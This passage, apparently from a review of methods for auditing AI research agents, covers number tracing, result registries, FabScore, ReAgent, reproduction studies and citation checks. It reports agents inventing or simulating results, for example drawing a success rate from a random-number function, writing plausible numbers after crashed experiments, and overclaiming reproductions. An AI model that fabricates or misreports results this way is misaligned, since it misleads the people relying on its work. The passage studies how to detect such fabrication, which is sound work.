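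Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the typical failure is misattribution rather than invention. The 47-to-6 split is weaker evidence for this than it seems. When they tested values that were wrong by construction, 88% matched something in the agent's files. An invented number would therefore usually match something too, and a labeller would count it as misattributed. In one of their examples, the only match for a reported multiplier of 1.57 was a timing line of 1.57 seconds, and the agent is unlikely to have copied its result from there.

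The kinds of matches found are better evidence. A baseline's score reported under the proposed method's name is a recognisable copying mistake, and so is a single run's result presented as an average. The benchmark's failures, which were mostly mismatches between a paper and its files, support the same conclusion. Counted criterion by criterion, submissions failed 52% of the criteria that compare the paper with the code and 38% of those on tracing numbers. Typical failures were a paper that claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320, and another that claimed ten repetitions when the agent had run nine.

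Automatically checking whether a number appears anywhere in the files is nearly useless for finding such errors. This test accepted 87% of the unsupported numbers in one sample and 95% in another. The program with word scores and decoys did much better. It certified 85 of the 211 numbers, and 78 of those were traceable, a precision of 92%.

The program achieves this by certifying few numbers. It certifies about a third of the traceable ones, after correcting for the sample, which deliberately included many certified numbers. Of the 126 numbers it left uncertified, 80 were traceable. It often missed these because the sentence reported several results, so a smaller share of its words matched the true source, or because a log line with a generic label scored higher than the true source.

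The two safeguards protect against different errors. The word score separates traceable from misattributed numbers, and reaches a precision of 92% on its own. Adding the decoy test doesn't improve precision in the labelled sample and lowers recall somewhat, but it reduces the share of deliberately wrong values that the program certifies from 18.9% to 1.3%. A company could drop the decoy test if it worries mainly about misattributed numbers, but should keep it if it suspects that some numbers are made up.

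### Adding an AI verifier

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave the labelling task to Claude Opus 5.5. It received the written instructions, the text around the number and the three best-matching entries, but no access to the files. They compared the methods on 129 numbers that they hadn't used for any tuning, 94 of them traceable:

| Method | Accepted | Of these, traceable | Share of the 94 found |
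|---|---|---|---|
| Number appears anywhere in the files | 127 | 94 | 100% |
| Program with word scores and decoys | 57 | 51 | 54% |
| AI verifier | 102 | 91 | 97% |
| Program and AI verifier agree | 52 | 51 | 54% |

The AI verifier finds nearly everything, with the same precision as the program on these numbers. But across all 211 numbers, it accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the program accepted 7. All 19 were misattributed. Language models seem prone to accepting a match when the digits are right and the label is plausible.

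Requiring the program and the AI verifier to agree removes five of the program's six wrong certificates and none of its correct ones. When only the AI verifier accepts a number, it is right 80% of the time, which is too low for a final verdict but helps a reviewer decide where to look first. The AI verifier also depends on the program to pick the three entries it sees.

These figures come from a small sample. The program's most independent test used eight submissions that played no part in its development. The program certified 29 of their numbers, and 27 were traceable. The true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 99%. Pooling all 85 certified numbers narrows the range to 84–97%. Both labellers also helped write the study. They agreed on 45 of the 48 numbers they both labelled, after one of them revised four labels that broke the written rules.

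Relying on a single benchmark is the greater limitation. All the papers report computational experiments, use a text format that a program can read easily, and have their results in labelled files. A business report built on spreadsheets and database queries would need a different program, and its numbers might contain other kinds of errors.

### Comparing agents and judges

When Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran the program on the whole benchmark, it produced results for 99 submissions, which contained 14,577 numbers. Most of the other submissions had result files too large to process. The program certified 76% of the numbers from GPT-6 Astra and 63% of those from GPT-5.6 Sol, but only between 8% and 17% for each of the other seven agents.

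Alfaqeeh and colleagues interpret this gap as a difference in traceability, because in the labelled sample the program certified about half of the traceable numbers both for GPT-5.6 Sol and for the other agents. That comparison is doubtful because they drew the sample so that about 40% of the numbers from each submission were certified, which pushes the agents' rates together. Also, if the program certified only half of GPT-5.6 Sol's traceable numbers, it could hardly have certified 63% of all that agent's numbers. Part of the gap may come from how the agents label their files.

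The same doubt applies to the most surprising case, Claude Opus 5.5. The benchmark's judge rated its integrity about as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol's, yet the program certified only 14% of its numbers. The judge's assessment includes only two or three questions about traceability per submission, so it covers mainly headline figures. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that Opus 5.5 reports those correctly but is careless with the rest. They read 14 of its uncertified numbers and found that some were traceable after all and some appeared in no file. They treat their explanation as a hypothesis that still needs to be tested on its own labelled sample.

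Pass rates also depend on which model is the judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions that the benchmark's judge, GPT-6 Astra, had already graded, using the same instructions and criteria. Opus 5.5 passed 12 of them on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. Opus 5.5 passed seven that GPT-6 Astra had failed, and failed one that GPT-6 Astra had passed. Random variation doesn't explain these differences well, since each judge was highly consistent when it regraded the same submission.

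Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first, Anthropic's second and the open-weight models last. Measured in percentage points, Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, failing them on 8.1% of criteria compared with the other judge's 16.7%. For OpenAI's agents, the share was 1.3% compared with 3.5%. Opus 5.5 could be favouring its own developer's models, but the difference between the groups isn't statistically significant, and the relative drop was larger for OpenAI. The two judges also ran in different software with different access to files. Nobody has resolved their individual disagreements by hand, so it's unclear which judge is more accurate. The ranking of the groups looks more reliable than any figure for the share of papers that pass.

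### Checking numbers while the agent writes

A program that certifies a third of the traceable numbers leaves people to check the other two thirds. It may be easier to keep unsupported numbers out of the paper. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes a research idea through experiments to a finished paper and restricts the numbers its writing agent can use.

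While the experiments run, the system records every individual result, mean and standard deviation for each experimental condition in a registry. The writing agent can read the registry but can't change it, and it receives tables already filled in from it. Once the draft is complete, a program extracts every number and looks it up in the registry under the condition it describes. If a number in the abstract, the experiments or the results has no match, the system rejects the paper. In other sections, it replaces an unmatched number with a visible placeholder.

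Liu and colleagues tested the agent without this verification on ten research topics, taking the best of three attempts for each. Five papers reached the acceptance score, up from three with verification. They inspected those five by hand and found that three contained values no run had recorded. With verification in place, they found no such values. Ten topics is a small sample, but the result suggests that the agent fills gaps with made-up numbers if nothing prevents it, and that a grader rates such papers higher than papers that report only recorded values.

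A registry of recorded values may not include numbers that a writer legitimately calculates from them later. The 3.2-point gap in the customer-message report, for example, is the difference between two recorded scores but isn't itself recorded. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *VeriLoop* with a program that compares reports with logs. The program blocked two of nine sound projects, one of them because the report described a value as "1.4598 percentage points below" another while the log recorded −1.4598.

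In *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026), the agent writes a recipe for every number it types, which is a few lines of code that compute the value from the raw data. A program reruns the recipe and checks that the result rounds to the number in the text. The agent may not put the printed number into the recipe or read it from its own notes.

They compared this with their earlier design, a lookup of stored values that works differently from the registry in *AutoResearchClaw*. The test used 300 numbers that agents had added or changed while revising papers. Two AI auditors agreed that 13 were wrong. The lookup caught 1 of them and the recipes caught 12, with about the same number of false alarms. Most of the numbers were new calculations, so they often had no stored value to match, and in a large folder a wrong number is usually close to some stored value.

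The timing of the check matters as much as what it does. Nguyen and Bagci planted up to six errors in each of 24 papers and had Claude Sonnet 5.5 revise them. With no check, an average of 3.08 errors remained. When the agent could choose whether to run the check, the average was 2.96. When the check ran automatically after every edit and sent the agent the correct value, no errors remained, even when the agent was instructed not to weaken the paper's headline results. In terms of the earlier model, an optional check adds nothing to k unless the agent runs it. But the planted errors were an easy case, because each number already had a correct recipe.

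An agent can also link each number to a source as it writes. Meng and colleagues' system adds a tag to every sentence that contains a number. The tag points to a line of the experiment log, and a program checks the number against that line. The program accepted 627 of 639 numbers, and most of the 12 failures were extraction errors. But it tolerates a relative difference of 5%, which is wide enough to accept a sentence that reports 91.4% for the trained model when the tag points to the keyword baseline's 88.2%.

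### What a registry cannot catch

A registry can confirm that a run produced a number, but not that the number answers the question. In one project that Liu and colleagues describe, the system compared eight ways of estimating a model's accuracy from little data. All eight showed exactly zero bias and zero variance, which almost certainly means that the experiment had failed to tell them apart. A warning about identical conditions appeared during the run, but the system continued and wrote a paper, which passed the number check because the zeros were real measurements.

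The agent's description of a number can also be slightly wrong. A member of Nguyen and Bagci's team recalculated a selection of the 300 numbers by hand and found 16 errors, 14 of which the recipes had caught. In the other two cases, the recipe correctly computed a similar quantity, but not the one the paper described. One paper reported 14 data series, and the recipe also counted 14, but two were variants of others, so the number should have been 12.

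A registry is also unreliable if the agent can write to its logs, because the agent can then record a result that no experiment produced, and every later check against the logs will confirm it. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) therefore calls for records that nobody can alter unnoticed, made during the run by a process outside the author's control. Liu and colleagues' system partly meets this requirement, since it sends experiment results through a module that the agent's code can't modify.

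Even an untouched log can hold a wrong result if the code that produced it is faulty, like the scoring script in the customer-message example. In one project that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent divided the errors in each segment of its data by the size of the whole dataset instead of the segment, which made every error figure in the report wrong. Their number-tracing program flagged nothing because the report matched the log.

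## Comparing a report with its code and running it again

A log shows what a program printed, but not whether the program did what the report describes. An auditor can check this by comparing the code with the report, or by running the code again and comparing the new output with the reported numbers.

An auditor can find different faults by reading code than by rerunning it. The faulty scoring script in the customer-message example will print 91.4% however often the auditor runs it, so the auditor has to read it to find the fault. Suppose instead that the script is sound, but the agent typed 91.4% into the log after a run that scored 87%. The report now matches both the log and the code, and the auditor can find the error only by running the script again.

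### FabScore step by step

*FabScore*, a system Chen, Zhao and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compares a paper with its code and runs the code again. A coding agent receives the paper and code and works through four steps.

The agent first extracts the claims, which are the numbers in the tables, the numerical results in the text of the results section, and the figures. It skips values that the researchers chose rather than measured, such as the number of training rounds, and statements without a number, such as "significant improvement". From the customer-message report, it would extract the 91.4%, the 88.2% and the 3.2 points, but not the sentence about Okafor.

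The agent then reads the code and the saved results without running anything. It settles a claim at this stage if it finds a clear conflict with the paper or enough evidence in the paper's favour. Missing code doesn't count as a conflict. To verify a figure, the agent has to find the data behind it as well as the finished image file.

Only the claims that reading leaves open go on to the third step, in which the agent runs the code. If a file is missing, the agent must first try to regenerate it with the paper's own scripts, which it may not change. Finally, it gives each claim one of six verdicts:

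| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Verified | Code, saved results or a new run support the claim |
| Data fabrication | The code uses different data from the data in the paper |
| Experiment fabrication | The code follows a different procedure from the one in the paper |
| Result fabrication | Data and procedure match, but the reported number conflicts with what the code produces |
| No code files | The folder contains nothing relevant to the claim |
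| Insufficient evidence | The folder contains something relevant, but not enough to decide |

Chen and colleagues count the last two verdicts as unverifiable.

If a claim has several faults, the agent names only the earliest one, in the order data, experiment, result. One conference submission reported a 15–30% improvement in detecting anomalies in real datasets, but its code created synthetic data in place of the real data and contained a typed-in list of scores. The typed-in scores are a fault in the experiment, but the data fault comes first, so the verdict was data fabrication. The result category therefore leaves out every wrong number whose data or procedure was also wrong.

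### A success rate from a random-number function

Another submission to the same conference reported a success rate of 85.5 ± 4.5% for its method, BiCA. The paper defined the success rate as the share of episodes that reach the task's goal within a limited number of steps. The evaluation script set a fixed rate of 0.85 and simulated the results with np.random.normal(), a function that draws random numbers around a given value, instead of running the episodes and counting the successes.

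Most of the checks described so far would miss this. The percentage is arithmetically possible. If the script saved its output, the number is also in the log under the right label, and a tracing program could certify it. Running the script again gives another value near 85%, or the same value if the script fixes the starting point of its random numbers. Only someone who reads the code will notice that the number doesn't depend on any episode. FabScore classified this as experiment fabrication.

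### What FabScore found in 144 papers

Chen and colleagues ran FabScore on 144 AI-generated papers containing 6,978 claims. It classified 50.0% of the claims as verified, 28.8% as unverifiable and 21.2% as fabricated. The fabricated claims consisted of experiment fabrication (16.8% of all claims), result fabrication (3.0%) and data fabrication (1.4%).

The papers come from three automated research systems and from Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with an AI as the main author:

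| Source | Papers | Claims | Verified | Unverifiable | Judged fabricated | Papers with at least one fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist (2024) | 30 | 1,271 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent (2025) | 30 | 530 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted (2025) | 27 | 2,438 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected (2025) | 27 | 1,387 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |
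| FARS (2026) | 30 | 1,352 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

According to the paper's text, MLR-Agent had the highest share of fabricated claims, but the paper's chart shows a slightly higher share for the rejected conference submissions.

The overall fabrication rate of 21.2% depends heavily on this mix of sources. About half of the fabricated claims come from the 27 rejected submissions. The accepted submissions have a much lower rate, 11.7%, but FabScore could settle fewer than a third of their claims, and it judged 37% of those it settled to be fabricated.

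FARS is the newest system and has almost no fabricated claims. Chen and colleagues suggest this may be because it uses more advanced models and divides the work among several agents. They think AI Scientist did fairly well for its age because it starts from fixed datasets and prepared code. All the papers come from systems from 2024 to 2026, some built on models as old as GPT-4o, so the overall rate is a poor guide to how current agents perform.

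An AI model also sorted the fabricated claims by cause. In 44.6% of the 1,174 experiment fabrications, simulated or typed-in values replaced part of the experiment, as in the BiCA case. In another 24.0%, a formula or measure was wrong, and in 18.8% the program's logic differed from the description. Nearly two thirds of the 99 data fabrications used synthetic data where the paper described real data.

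Of the 206 result fabrications, 85.9% conflicted with a saved log or results file. One FARS paper reported a change of about 10 percentage points where the results file had 2.2. Running the code again exposed only about 21 claims by producing a different number. It also helped to verify claims, but finding the faults in this sample seems to have required careful reading more than computing power.

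For *MLR-Bench* (2025), Chen, Xiong and colleagues had Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, carry out the experiments for ten research tasks. According to their AI judge, the results of eight tasks relied on synthetic or placeholder data, which is the source of the figure of 80% fabricated or invalid results. Often, an experiment crashed and the agent generated plausible numbers instead of reporting the failure, even when explicitly told not to fabricate results. The 80% figure is now mainly of historical interest because it comes from only ten tasks and a model that is long out of date.

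### Precision without recall

Six AI researchers checked the accusations FabScore made in 30 of the papers. Two of them examined each accusation separately and then agreed on a verdict. With Claude Code as the checking agent, they confirmed 142 of 144 accusations, a precision of 98.6%. With OpenAI's Codex, they confirmed 270 of 337, or 80.1%. The reviewers could see FabScore's verdict and explanation for each claim, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

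The reviewers checked only claims that FabScore had flagged, so they measured precision, not recall. On the same 30 papers, they confirmed 270 fabrications flagged by Codex and 142 flagged by Claude Code. If the two agents divided the papers into claims in the same way, Claude Code's recall was at most 142 of 270, or 53%. The figures for all 144 papers come from Claude Code, so the true share of fabricated claims by this definition could be well above 21.2%.

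FabScore still finds far more than AI reviewers do. It flagged 1,027 claims in 38 of the conference submissions, and the AI reviews of those submissions criticised only 142 (14%) of those claims. Of the 49 reviews that caught something, most pointed to a contradiction within the paper, and only two compared the text with code.

### Fabricated or misattributed

In FabScore, "fabrication" covers any clear conflict between a paper and its code or results, including an honest programming mistake. Its instructions also classify a number taken from another run as result fabrication. Alfaqeeh and colleagues call such a number misattributed, and most of the unsupported numbers they found were of this kind. The customer-message report shows how the two schemes would label the same behaviour:

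| What the agent did | Alfaqeeh and colleagues | FabScore |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the keyword list's 88.2% as the model's score | Misattributed | Result fabrication |
| Reported a score that is in no file | Not found | Result fabrication if a file or a new run contradicts it |
| Logged a random number near 0.914 as the accuracy and reported it | Traceable | Experiment fabrication |
| Tested on invented messages but described them as real | Traceable | Data fabrication |

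The two findings are compatible because Alfaqeeh and colleagues study where a number came from. They would not count a simulated accuracy as unsupported if it had a matching log entry, whereas in FabScore's results it belongs to the largest category of fabrication. Where the two studies overlap, they agree fairly well, because most of the result fabrications in FabScore conflict with a stored file, and mixed-up runs fall into the same category.

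The papers differ as well. In the newer submissions that Alfaqeeh and colleagues reanalysed, only 1% of the criteria on hard-coded values failed, a far lower rate than for the criteria on agreement between paper and code. FabScore would probably label many of these disagreements between paper and code as experiment fabrication, so a finding that 21% of claims are "fabricated" does not mean that agents made up a fifth of their numbers.

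### ReAgent

ReAgent, which Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond the Text*, turns claims into checks that a computer can run. For each claim, it records the method, data, measure, settings, reported value and where the claim appears in the report. It then finds the matching code and notes any disagreement. If checking the claim requires running the code, ReAgent lists the files needed and the expected output.

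ReAgent uses one agent to plan the check and another to carry it out. The second agent may repair a file path or install missing software, but may not alter the method. Each check ends as matched, mismatched, blocked or not reproduced. The "blocked" label separates checks that couldn't take place from claims that are wrong. One repository's reported image-quality score was 32.24, but ReAgent obtained only 30.66. The file supposed to hold the trained model was actually a web page, so ReAgent classified the claim as blocked, not mismatched.

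To test ReAgent, Shen and colleagues took 188 repositories from AutoSOTA, an automated research system. They set aside 92 as unverifiable, 79 of them because a dataset or trained model was unavailable. For the other 96, they worked out the correct verdicts by hand, using AI models to suggest possible problems.

In 78.13% of the repositories, ReAgent correctly judged whether the code and text agreed. In 90.63%, it correctly judged whether a run supported the reported results. It got both right in 70.83% (68 of 96), while Codex, given the same material, got both right in 35.42%.

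ReAgent's 78.13% accuracy is only about 7 percentage points higher than a program would have scored by never reporting a disagreement between code and text. Such a program would have been right 71% of the time, because only 28 of the 96 repositories contained a disagreement. ReAgent found 23 of the 28, but the published scores imply that it also raised 16 false alarms.

In the test, 33 of the 96 repositories reproduced their reported numbers, but in 8 of those 33 the code did not match the text. An auditor who only reran the code would have passed all eight, while ReAgent's reading stage caught seven of them.

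A check that starts from the paper's claims can miss things the paper never mentions. For example, a script might train ten models and keep the best one, while the paper describes a single model. *Dude* (2026), another system for comparing papers with code, therefore also checks the code against the paper. One agent searches the code for notable steps that the extracted claims don't cover, and another discards the trivial ones and compares the rest with the paper.

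### Missing material and cost

An auditor often can't rerun the work. Ding and colleagues surveyed the literature on AI research systems and found that 83% of the entries disclose code, but only 38% disclose random seeds and execution traces. They point out that code which runs may still not reproduce a paper's numbers.

Released code may not run at first. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested two agents on 54 papers whose archives often had missing software, hard-coded file paths or outdated program versions. Ten of the papers lacked the data or code needed for a rerun, and both agents recognised all ten. Current agents can apparently tell when a check is impossible, at least if they are allowed to give that answer.

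In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured how much missing material matters by having four agents try to reproduce one central result from each of 100 machine-learning papers. The best agent succeeded on 41% of the papers that came with code, data and trained models. The best rate was 27% where the agent had to train the model itself, and 15% where it also had to write the code.

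The average attempt cost $12.21, but most attempts failed, so each confirmed reproduction cost $66. More computing time alone would probably not have helped, because the failed attempts used only 29% of their allowance on average. In 63 of the 400 attempts, the agent rebuilt the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of the cost, so stronger agents might do better. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026), an agent running GPT-5.4 completed all 12 of its attempts on four papers without the original code. Four papers is a small sample, and an attempt counted as complete if it passed validation checks on a list of targets recorded for that run, so the success rates in the two studies aren't directly comparable.

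When an agent reruns an experiment, its report on the rerun also needs checking. In Salunkhe and colleagues' test, the agents claimed 128 successful reproductions, while an AI auditor that examined their logs and outputs confirmed 73. One agent, MiniMax-M2.7, claimed 43, and the auditor confirmed 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed too few, reporting 19 when the auditor confirmed 27.

### When a new run gives a different number

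Training a model usually involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so two correct runs can give different results. Suppose the customer-message model, trained five times, scores 90.6%, 90.8%, 91.0%, 91.2% and 91.4%. The standard deviation is about 0.32 points. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.32, or about 0.45 points, so a new run within about 0.9 points of the reported figure would not be unusual, but a score of 87% would need an explanation.

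If the agent had trained all five models and reported only the 91.4%, most new runs would land a little below it. A single lower result could also be bad luck, so it takes several reruns to tell the difference.

Often nobody knows how much results normally vary. In 76 of the 400 attempts that Salunkhe and colleagues analysed, the agent followed the paper's method faithfully, but its result fell outside the permitted range around the published value. They had no human reproductions to compare with, so they couldn't tell whether the agent had made a mistake or randomness and hardware had caused the difference. Results also conflicted at a 2026 event that Abid describes in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*. Participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 conference papers, and independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 of them.

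### Experiments that repeat exactly but are badly designed

Even an exact match doesn't show that an experiment is sound. A customer-message model tested only on messages from before Christmas will score 91.4% on every rerun, even though the test leaves out later messages. Shen and colleagues say that ReAgent can likewise pass a repository whose code matches the report when the experimental design is inappropriate.

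To test the design, an auditor has to change some of the choices made in the analysis. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) uses agents to repeat the analyses of ten published studies under different choices and check whether each main estimate holds up. In the customer-message example, the auditor would score the model on messages from several different months. The assessments cost $28 to $96 per paper and took 2.0 to 4.9 hours of agent time. The agents can make mistakes too, and an estimate that shifts under a different choice doesn't by itself mean that the original study was flawed.

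## Checking statements and citations against sources

Neither reading the agent's code nor rerunning it can test the sentence about Okafor, which an auditor has to compare with the study itself. Suppose the agent wrote a longer version of that sentence:

> Okafor's 2023 study of 60 delivery companies found that they misfile long messages most often, which delays the answer by two days.

Some of this is right and some is wrong, so one verdict on the whole sentence would tell the manager little. Most checking methods therefore begin by splitting a sentence into single claims:

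1. Okafor published a study in 2023.
2. The study covered 60 delivery companies.
3. It found that they misfile long messages most often.
4. This delays the answer by two days.

The checker then restores the context lost in the split. In the third claim, "they" means the 60 companies, and "most often" means more often than shorter messages. In the fourth, "this" means the misfiling. A checker that took "this" to mean the length of the message would test a different claim and might pass it.

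Next, the checker looks for evidence and finds the study, which reports that the 60 companies took two days longer to answer long messages than short ones. The study contains nothing about misfiling.

This evidence supports the first two claims. It refutes the third, because the full text contains everything the study reports and includes no result on misfiling. Whether the companies actually misfile long messages is unverifiable from this source. The fourth claim is also unverifiable, because the study measured a delay but didn't trace it to misfiling.

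A sentence holds only if all its claims hold, so this one fails. The auditor should still keep the four verdicts so the author can see which words to change.

### Factual precision

*FActScore* (2023) turned this procedure into a score for long texts:

factual precision = supported claims / all claims

The sentence about Okafor scores 2/4, or 50%. To score a model, *FActScore* averages the result over all the answers the model gives.

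The score depends on how finely the checker splits the text. If it separates Okafor's authorship from the year, and the number of companies from their line of business, the sentence has six claims. Four of them are supported, so precision rises to 67%. If the checker doesn't split the sentence at all, precision is zero.

Padding has a similar effect. The agent could add that customers send messages of different lengths and that companies sort messages before answering them. Both claims are true and easy to support, so adding them would raise the text's precision from 50% (two of four claims) to 67% (four of six). The manager would learn nothing new, and the mistake about misfiling would still be there.

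An agent can also raise its score by leaving things out, because *FActScore* measures precision and not recall. A model may score higher if it states fewer facts or declines difficult questions. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, lists further assumptions behind the score, including that every claim matters equally, so a wrong year lowers the score as much as a wrong main finding. Comparisons between systems are therefore fair only if the same checker splits all the texts into claims, and even then the number of claims should appear next to the percentage.

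### What a citation check has to establish

A citation raises four separate questions:

| Question | Where to look | The sentence about Okafor |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cited work exist? | Indexes of publications | Yes |
| Does it say this? | The text of the work | No, it reports answering times |
| Is the statement true? | All relevant evidence, including other studies | Unknown |
| Does the sentence keep the source's certainty? | The limits and doubts in the source | Matters once the content is right |

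Suppose the agent corrects the sentence to "Companies take longest to answer long messages". The study supports the new wording, at least for 60 delivery companies. If Okafor warned that the pattern might not hold in other industries, the corrected sentence is still broader than its source.

AI-generated work can cite an invented source for a true statement, or give an accurate reference to a work that doesn't support the statement. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) give an example from their own company. An AI-drafted message credited an attorney with an appeal court decision that the attorney had written about but never litigated. The attorney and the decision were real and connected, so the sentence read naturally and the company sent the message. Looking up the decision in an index of court decisions would not have exposed the error.

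### Looking up a reference

An existence check is the easiest part to automate. Liu and colleagues' research system, which also keeps a registry of permitted numbers, uses four look-ups:

1. It looks up the DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication, in the CrossRef registry.
2. It searches for the title in OpenAlex, an open index of research, and tolerates small differences.
3. It looks up the paper's number on the preprint server arXiv.
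4. It falls back on a second index, Semantic Scholar.

An AI model then judges whether the reference is relevant and labels it verified, suspicious or hallucinated. The system removes hallucinated references before it finishes the draft. Okafor's study would probably pass all of these checks, since it exists and is about customer messages.

Checking a citation takes several look-ups because a single field can mislead. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a research tool, cites work by Rao and Callison-Burch, who checked each field of the bibliographic entries across 931 papers and found that the DOI was consistently the least accurate. A reference to a real work can therefore have the wrong DOI, and an invented reference can carry the DOI of an unrelated paper, so the checker also has to compare the title and authors.

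Titles rarely match letter for letter, so *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measures how many characters have to change to turn one title into another, and flags a reference if its best match has a similarity of 0.9 or less. In a long title, that is a difference of one or two words. In real papers, 0.4% of references scored that low, compared with 50.3% of those generated by language models. The program compares only titles, so it accepts a real title with invented authors.

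A flagged reference may be real. Of 2,530 references that a program flagged in conference papers, 1,301 turned out to be valid after a longer search, 490 were websites or other non-academic sources, and only 739 were invalid. Sorting them took 16 research assistants about a month. One incorrect title, for a real paper on a method called AugMix, appeared in 16 papers. The error probably came from a reviewing website whose "cite" button returned the wrong title.

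*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) found the same thing in 9,281 references from 50 survey papers about AI. The automatic check left 326 references for a second pass and manual review, and only 13 of them were fabricated. That is 0.14% of the checkable references, about a hundredth of a rate an earlier study reported.

Asking a language model whether a reference looks real is no substitute for looking it up. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models 100 references, half of them invalid, and the models judged 38% correctly on average, which is worse than guessing. The models were from 2024 and 2025 and could search the web only through an outside service, which may not have given them their full tools. Current models with proper search should do better because of the search.

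### Statements that the listed sources don't support

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine public AI search and research tools on 303 questions to see whether their sources support the sentences that cite them. About half were debate questions, and experts in various fields contributed the others. Some of the tools had a deep research mode, in which an agent searches the web in many steps and writes a long report with citations.

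An AI model split each answer into statements and removed those that didn't address the question. It then filled in two grids, each with a row for every statement and a column for every listed source. One grid recorded which sources each statement cited, and the other recorded which sources supported it.

The paper illustrates this with an answer that makes seven statements, six of them relevant, and lists five sources. No source supports the third statement, so one in six relevant statements is unsupported. Four of the answer's seven citations point to a source that supports the statement, so its citation accuracy is 4/7. The sixth statement shows why the two measures differ, because it cites a source that doesn't support it although another source on the list does.

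The results for the deep research modes in August 2025 varied enormously:

| System | Statements no listed source supports | Citations that support their statement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| You.com | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity | 97.5% | 58.0% |

The paper's text gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%, not 50.3%. Perplexity's figures are also hard to reconcile. If 58% of its citations support their statements, more than 2.5% of its statements should have support, unless most of the supporting citations belong to statements that the study removed as irrelevant.

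There are other reasons to be cautious about the highest figures. The AI judge's verdicts on whether statements were supported correlated only moderately with human verdicts (0.62 on 100 cases). The researchers also left out the roughly 15% of web pages they couldn't read, so a statement whose only support was on one of those pages may have been counted as unsupported. These problems can't easily explain the large gap between GPT-5 and the other systems, but they make the exact percentages doubtful.

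*DeepTRACE* compares a statement with the sources its report lists. *DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a statement is right, even if it has no citation. Its agent divides a report into parts and extracts statements about numbers, events, dates, places and people. It then searches the web for evidence and labels each statement right, wrong or unknown.

They applied this to 900 reports that nine systems wrote on the same 100 tasks in the second half of 2025. The share of right statements ranged from 59% for Perplexity to 82% for Manus. For every system, more statements were "unknown" than "wrong". Between 4% and 15% of statements contradicted the evidence, depending on the system.

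Factual precision alone is a limited way to compare reports. About 76% of the checkable statements were right for both Gemini and DeepSeek, but the average Gemini report contained 87 such statements (67 right, 4 wrong) and the average DeepSeek report contained 25 (19 right, 2 wrong). A reader who wants a thorough overview might prefer Gemini, while one who has to check everything by hand might prefer DeepSeek.

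Both studies evaluated answers that Perplexity's deep research mode gave in the same month. *DeepTRACE* found that the sources it listed supported almost none of its statements, whereas *DeepResearchEval* found evidence elsewhere for more than half of the statements it checked. The questions differed and the *DeepTRACE* figure is doubtful, but one would expect this contrast if a system often states correct facts and cites the wrong pages for them.

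Wang and colleagues compared their agent's verdicts on 80 statements with those of four experts and found 73% agreement. An expert assisted by GPT-5.2 then re-examined 20 of the disagreements and judged the agent right in 70% of them. Expert labels evidently contain mistakes too, although the re-examination also relied on an AI model.

All these systems are more than a year old, but newer models still add claims that their sources don't contain, even when given the source text. Hobbs and Hinson cite a public ranking by the company Vectara, in which models summarise a supplied text. In October 2026 the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%, and all four did worse than GPT-4.1 from April 2025.

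### Conclusions firmer than their sources

A report can have a supporting source for each sentence and still draw a conclusion that goes too far. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call this smoothing in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. A smoothed claim is a conclusion drawn from several pieces of evidence, some of which support at least part of it, but the whole claim is stronger or broader than the evidence allows.

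The method first extracts the main conclusions from a report. For each conclusion, one agent searches every document the report cites for supporting passages, and another searches the same documents for passages that limit or contradict it. An AI model then groups the passages by topic, putting all the findings about speed together, for example. Finally, an AI judge scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. A score of 3 or more means the smoothing materially misleads the reader.

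They tested seven systems on questions from four benchmarks. On the largest set, with about 65 reports per system, these shares of conclusions scored 3 or more:

| System | Materially smoothed conclusions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% |
| QUEST | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% |
| DR Tulu | 61% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% |

QUEST and DR Tulu are open research agents, and the others are commercial systems. The order was similar on the other three benchmarks.

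Agents often combine results into one claim when nobody has tested them together. One report named three techniques for making large models faster and concluded that using all three would keep response times low. The sources showed that each technique can help in some settings, but they included no test of the combination. Agents also leave out the conditions under which a result holds, or present a partial remedy as a final one. One report said a method had "fundamentally resolved" a problem in training models across several institutions, when the sources showed only that the method reduces it.

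One cause seems to be that agents read little of what they cite. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 95 of the 496 documents it cited (19%), and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458 (2%). Luna worked mainly from search extracts with a median length of 585 characters. The limits of a finding often appear further down the page than the agent read.

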